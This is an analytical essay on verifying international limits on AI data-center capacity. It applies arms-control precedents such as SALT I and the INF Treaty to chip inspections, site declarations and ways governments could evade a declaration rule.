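A satellite could photograph the shaft of an open silo, but a data center's chips are under a roof from the day they arrive. Given Epoch AI's margin of error, a 100 MW site could easily look from outside like anything from 71 to 140 MW. Satellite images are better for detecting ten added chillers than for measuring whether a site is 15 percent over its limit, and they cannot show a change of chips at all. Inspectors or monitoring equipment would have to do that work.

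The simplest method is to count the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors visiting declared data centers, comparing the identifiers on the chips with the state's inventory, and checking that the total computing power is below the agreed limit. Inspectors could open a random sample of racks rather than all of them. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in about 1,390 racks of 72, and the owner has secretly put the new chips into 5 percent of the racks, raising the site's computing power by 10 percent. If inspectors opened 60 racks at random, they would have a better than 95 percent chance of finding at least one with the new chips.

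This arithmetic only works if inspectors can choose from all the racks, so they would also need the design checks that Baker and colleagues suggest. A count is also accurate only on the day of the visit. Inspectors could keep it current by recording the chips that enter and leave the data center, much as inspectors monitored former missile factories under the INF Treaty. According to Scher and colleagues, those inspectors stayed at the gates, where they could weigh and sometimes scan departing vehicles, but they could not go inside the plant. A blast wall with only two gates would make this kind of monitoring easier. Chips are easier to smuggle than missiles, because a missile needs a large truck and a person can carry several AI chips in a bag, but tripling the power of a 100 MW site that way would take a great many trips.

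Inspectors could do all of this without learning what the chips are computing. That makes a rule about capacity much less intrusive than a limit on training, which requires some knowledge of the work itself. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to get that knowledge while protecting secrets. Security features inside the chips could record their activity, devices on the network cables could intercept data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. They expect that governments could evade these methods until researchers improve them substantially. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal on-chip controls that could withstand a capable government that fears getting caught. A rule written soon would have to rely mainly on people, seals and cameras.

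A site's location also affects how much inspectors can see. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, because a government that lets inspectors into a base risks revealing other secrets. They also recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computers, which makes power readings easier to interpret. Both recommendations conflict somewhat with hardening. A military base already has guards, air defenses and perhaps bunkers, so it is an obvious place for a government to protect a data center.

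### Three old disputes under the new rule

**Shelters.** Crews removed the Minuteman shelters once the concrete had cured, but at a data center the protection itself may be a permanent cover. For example, a steel mesh over the chillers could stop a drone and still let air through, but it would make the fans hard to count from above. Clauses 2 and 5 therefore conflict more than the corresponding parts of SALT I did.

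Clause 5 deals with this by requiring the owner to replace whatever information the cover hides. For example, the owner could install the mesh after agreeing to share readings from a sealed power meter. If the owner refused, the mesh would have to come off. This improves on Article V of SALT I, which did not settle who had to prove what. The process would be too slow in a war, when an owner may need nets the same day. Scher and colleagues allow emergency movements of chips if the government reports them as soon as practicable. A similar exception could cover emergency protection, though governments would probably overuse it.

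The five-day deadline for replying would help less than it seems to. The dispute over the shelters took six years because the Soviet Union and the United States disliked each other's answers, not because they were slow to reply.

The Soviet launch-control silos looked like missile silos, and the United States never got proof that nobody could convert them. The equivalent would be a large data center that its owner says does ordinary cloud computing. Clause 1 avoids part of the argument by requiring a list of every site above 10 MW, whether or not it holds AI chips. Inspectors could then visit such a data center and confirm that it has no AI chips.

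But the visit wouldn't show what the building will hold next month, and a data center can change much faster than a control silo could. Colossus 2, for example, added about 450 MW between April and June 2026. The rule would establish a building's present use more reliably than SALT I did, but it would give other governments less time to react if that use changed. Because the rule would cover so many buildings, hundreds of sites with no AI chips would also need entries on the list and occasional visits.

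**Retired launchers.** This test exposes a gap in the six clauses. When the owner of the 100 MW site installs new chips, it could move the 100,000 old H100s to eleven sites of about 9 MW each. None of these sites would have to be on the list if the owner kept them unconnected. The owner would then have 400,000 H100-equivalents, counting the old and new chips together.

The rule needs a seventh clause to track chips after they leave a site. Scher and colleagues propose counting broken and surplus chips as working chips until officials certify their destruction. SALT I took a similar approach to launchers, though the Soviet Union fell behind on dismantling them. Destroying chips should involve fewer delays because a machine can shred them.

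The clause should also specify how far back it applies, to avoid another argument like the one over the 177 old American launchers. A data center rule could include every AI chip that still exists on the day the agreement is signed and exclude empty buildings, even those with power connections. Some governments would still complain about the empty buildings.

### Does a list help attackers?

A government that declares its data centers reveals their locations to potential enemies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks governments could accept this risk. Nearly all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

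A simpler reply for the largest sites is that attackers can already find them, as Iran did with the Abu Dhabi campus.

The objection is stronger for sites an attacker may not know about, such as a 12 MW site in an ordinary industrial building or a bunker under a hill. It is also stronger for details more useful to an attacker than the address, and a full declaration could show which substation feeds the site and where the backup generators are. Nuclear precedents are less reassuring here than Baker suggests, because a government that disclosed a missile base usually had other missiles to retaliate with, while most countries with data centers have no comparable deterrent.

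The objection is also hard to dismiss under an agreement like the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues want chips in known places partly so that other governments can disable them if a country keeps breaking the rules. A government would be right to see the register as a target list, among other things.

Governments could reduce the risk by limiting who sees which details. In START I, the agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams was classified. A data center rule could give other governments the location and total capacity of each site, and let inspectors study the detailed plans only at the site itself. That would keep the plans away from militias and criminals. It would offer less protection against a rival great power, which would receive the list as a party to the agreement and could choose intelligence officers as its inspectors.

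### Declaring new capacity or banning it

SALT I banned new missile silos, so a satellite photograph of one was enough to show that the Soviet Union had broken the agreement, whatever its explanation. A duty to declare data centers is harder to enforce from a photograph. Analysts who find a new data center have to check it against the list of declared sites. If it is missing, the government can call the omission a clerical error and add the site the next day, having lost very little by trying to hide it.

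A ban would also set a limit, which the illustrative rule does not. Under that rule, a country could declare ten new sites the size of Colossus 2, wait 180 days and build all of them. The rule would reduce surprise but would not slow anyone down, so it would help only slightly if the worry is that somebody will build superintelligence.

The main objections to a ban on new data centers are economic cost and fairness. The superpowers could stop digging silos with little effect on civilians, but data centers run banks, hospitals and shops, and a ban would stop their growth along with that of AI. It would also preserve the current ranking of countries. The United States accepted a lower number of launchers in 1972 partly because it was ahead in other ways, such as MIRVs. A country behind in both chips and algorithms would have little reason to accept a ban.

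Banning new sites would also stop owners from moving existing data centers, as SALT I did with silos. But many data centers are near cities, and Barnett and Scher suggest putting AI computing outside population centers as one way to make a war less harmful. A ban on new sites would encourage owners to fortify a suburban building even when replacing it with one in a desert would be better for people nearby.

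Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement than this one, but even theirs would not ban new data centers. It would let companies keep making chips as long as the chips go to declared facilities, and it would allow the Executive Council to cap annual chip production. Such a cap would be the closest equivalent to the SALT I freeze, because it would limit total production while leaving owners free to decide where to put the chips. Inspectors could enforce it at a small number of factories, but it would not limit the chips that already exist.

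Governments could also ban underground data centers and require only declarations for the rest. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. If that is right, a ban would put little burden on companies but would also prevent little construction. It would mainly affect small military sites, which governments would be least willing to give up and most able to hide. More governments might agree to a weaker rule that only requires notice of underground construction.

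The agreement's length and withdrawal terms also matter. Either party could leave the *Interim Agreement* with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and a departing country would have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips. A simple declaration rule would have no such penalty. A government could spend five years hardening its sites and then leave with the hardening intact, while its rivals would have only an increasingly outdated list of those sites.

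Past agreements suggest that declarations would come before bans. Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and that the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path in which the United States and China first exchange confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centers, and later negotiate limits.

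Early inspections under the nuclear nonproliferation system also show the risk of relying on lists of declared sites. According to Baker, these inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. Governments later strengthened the system.
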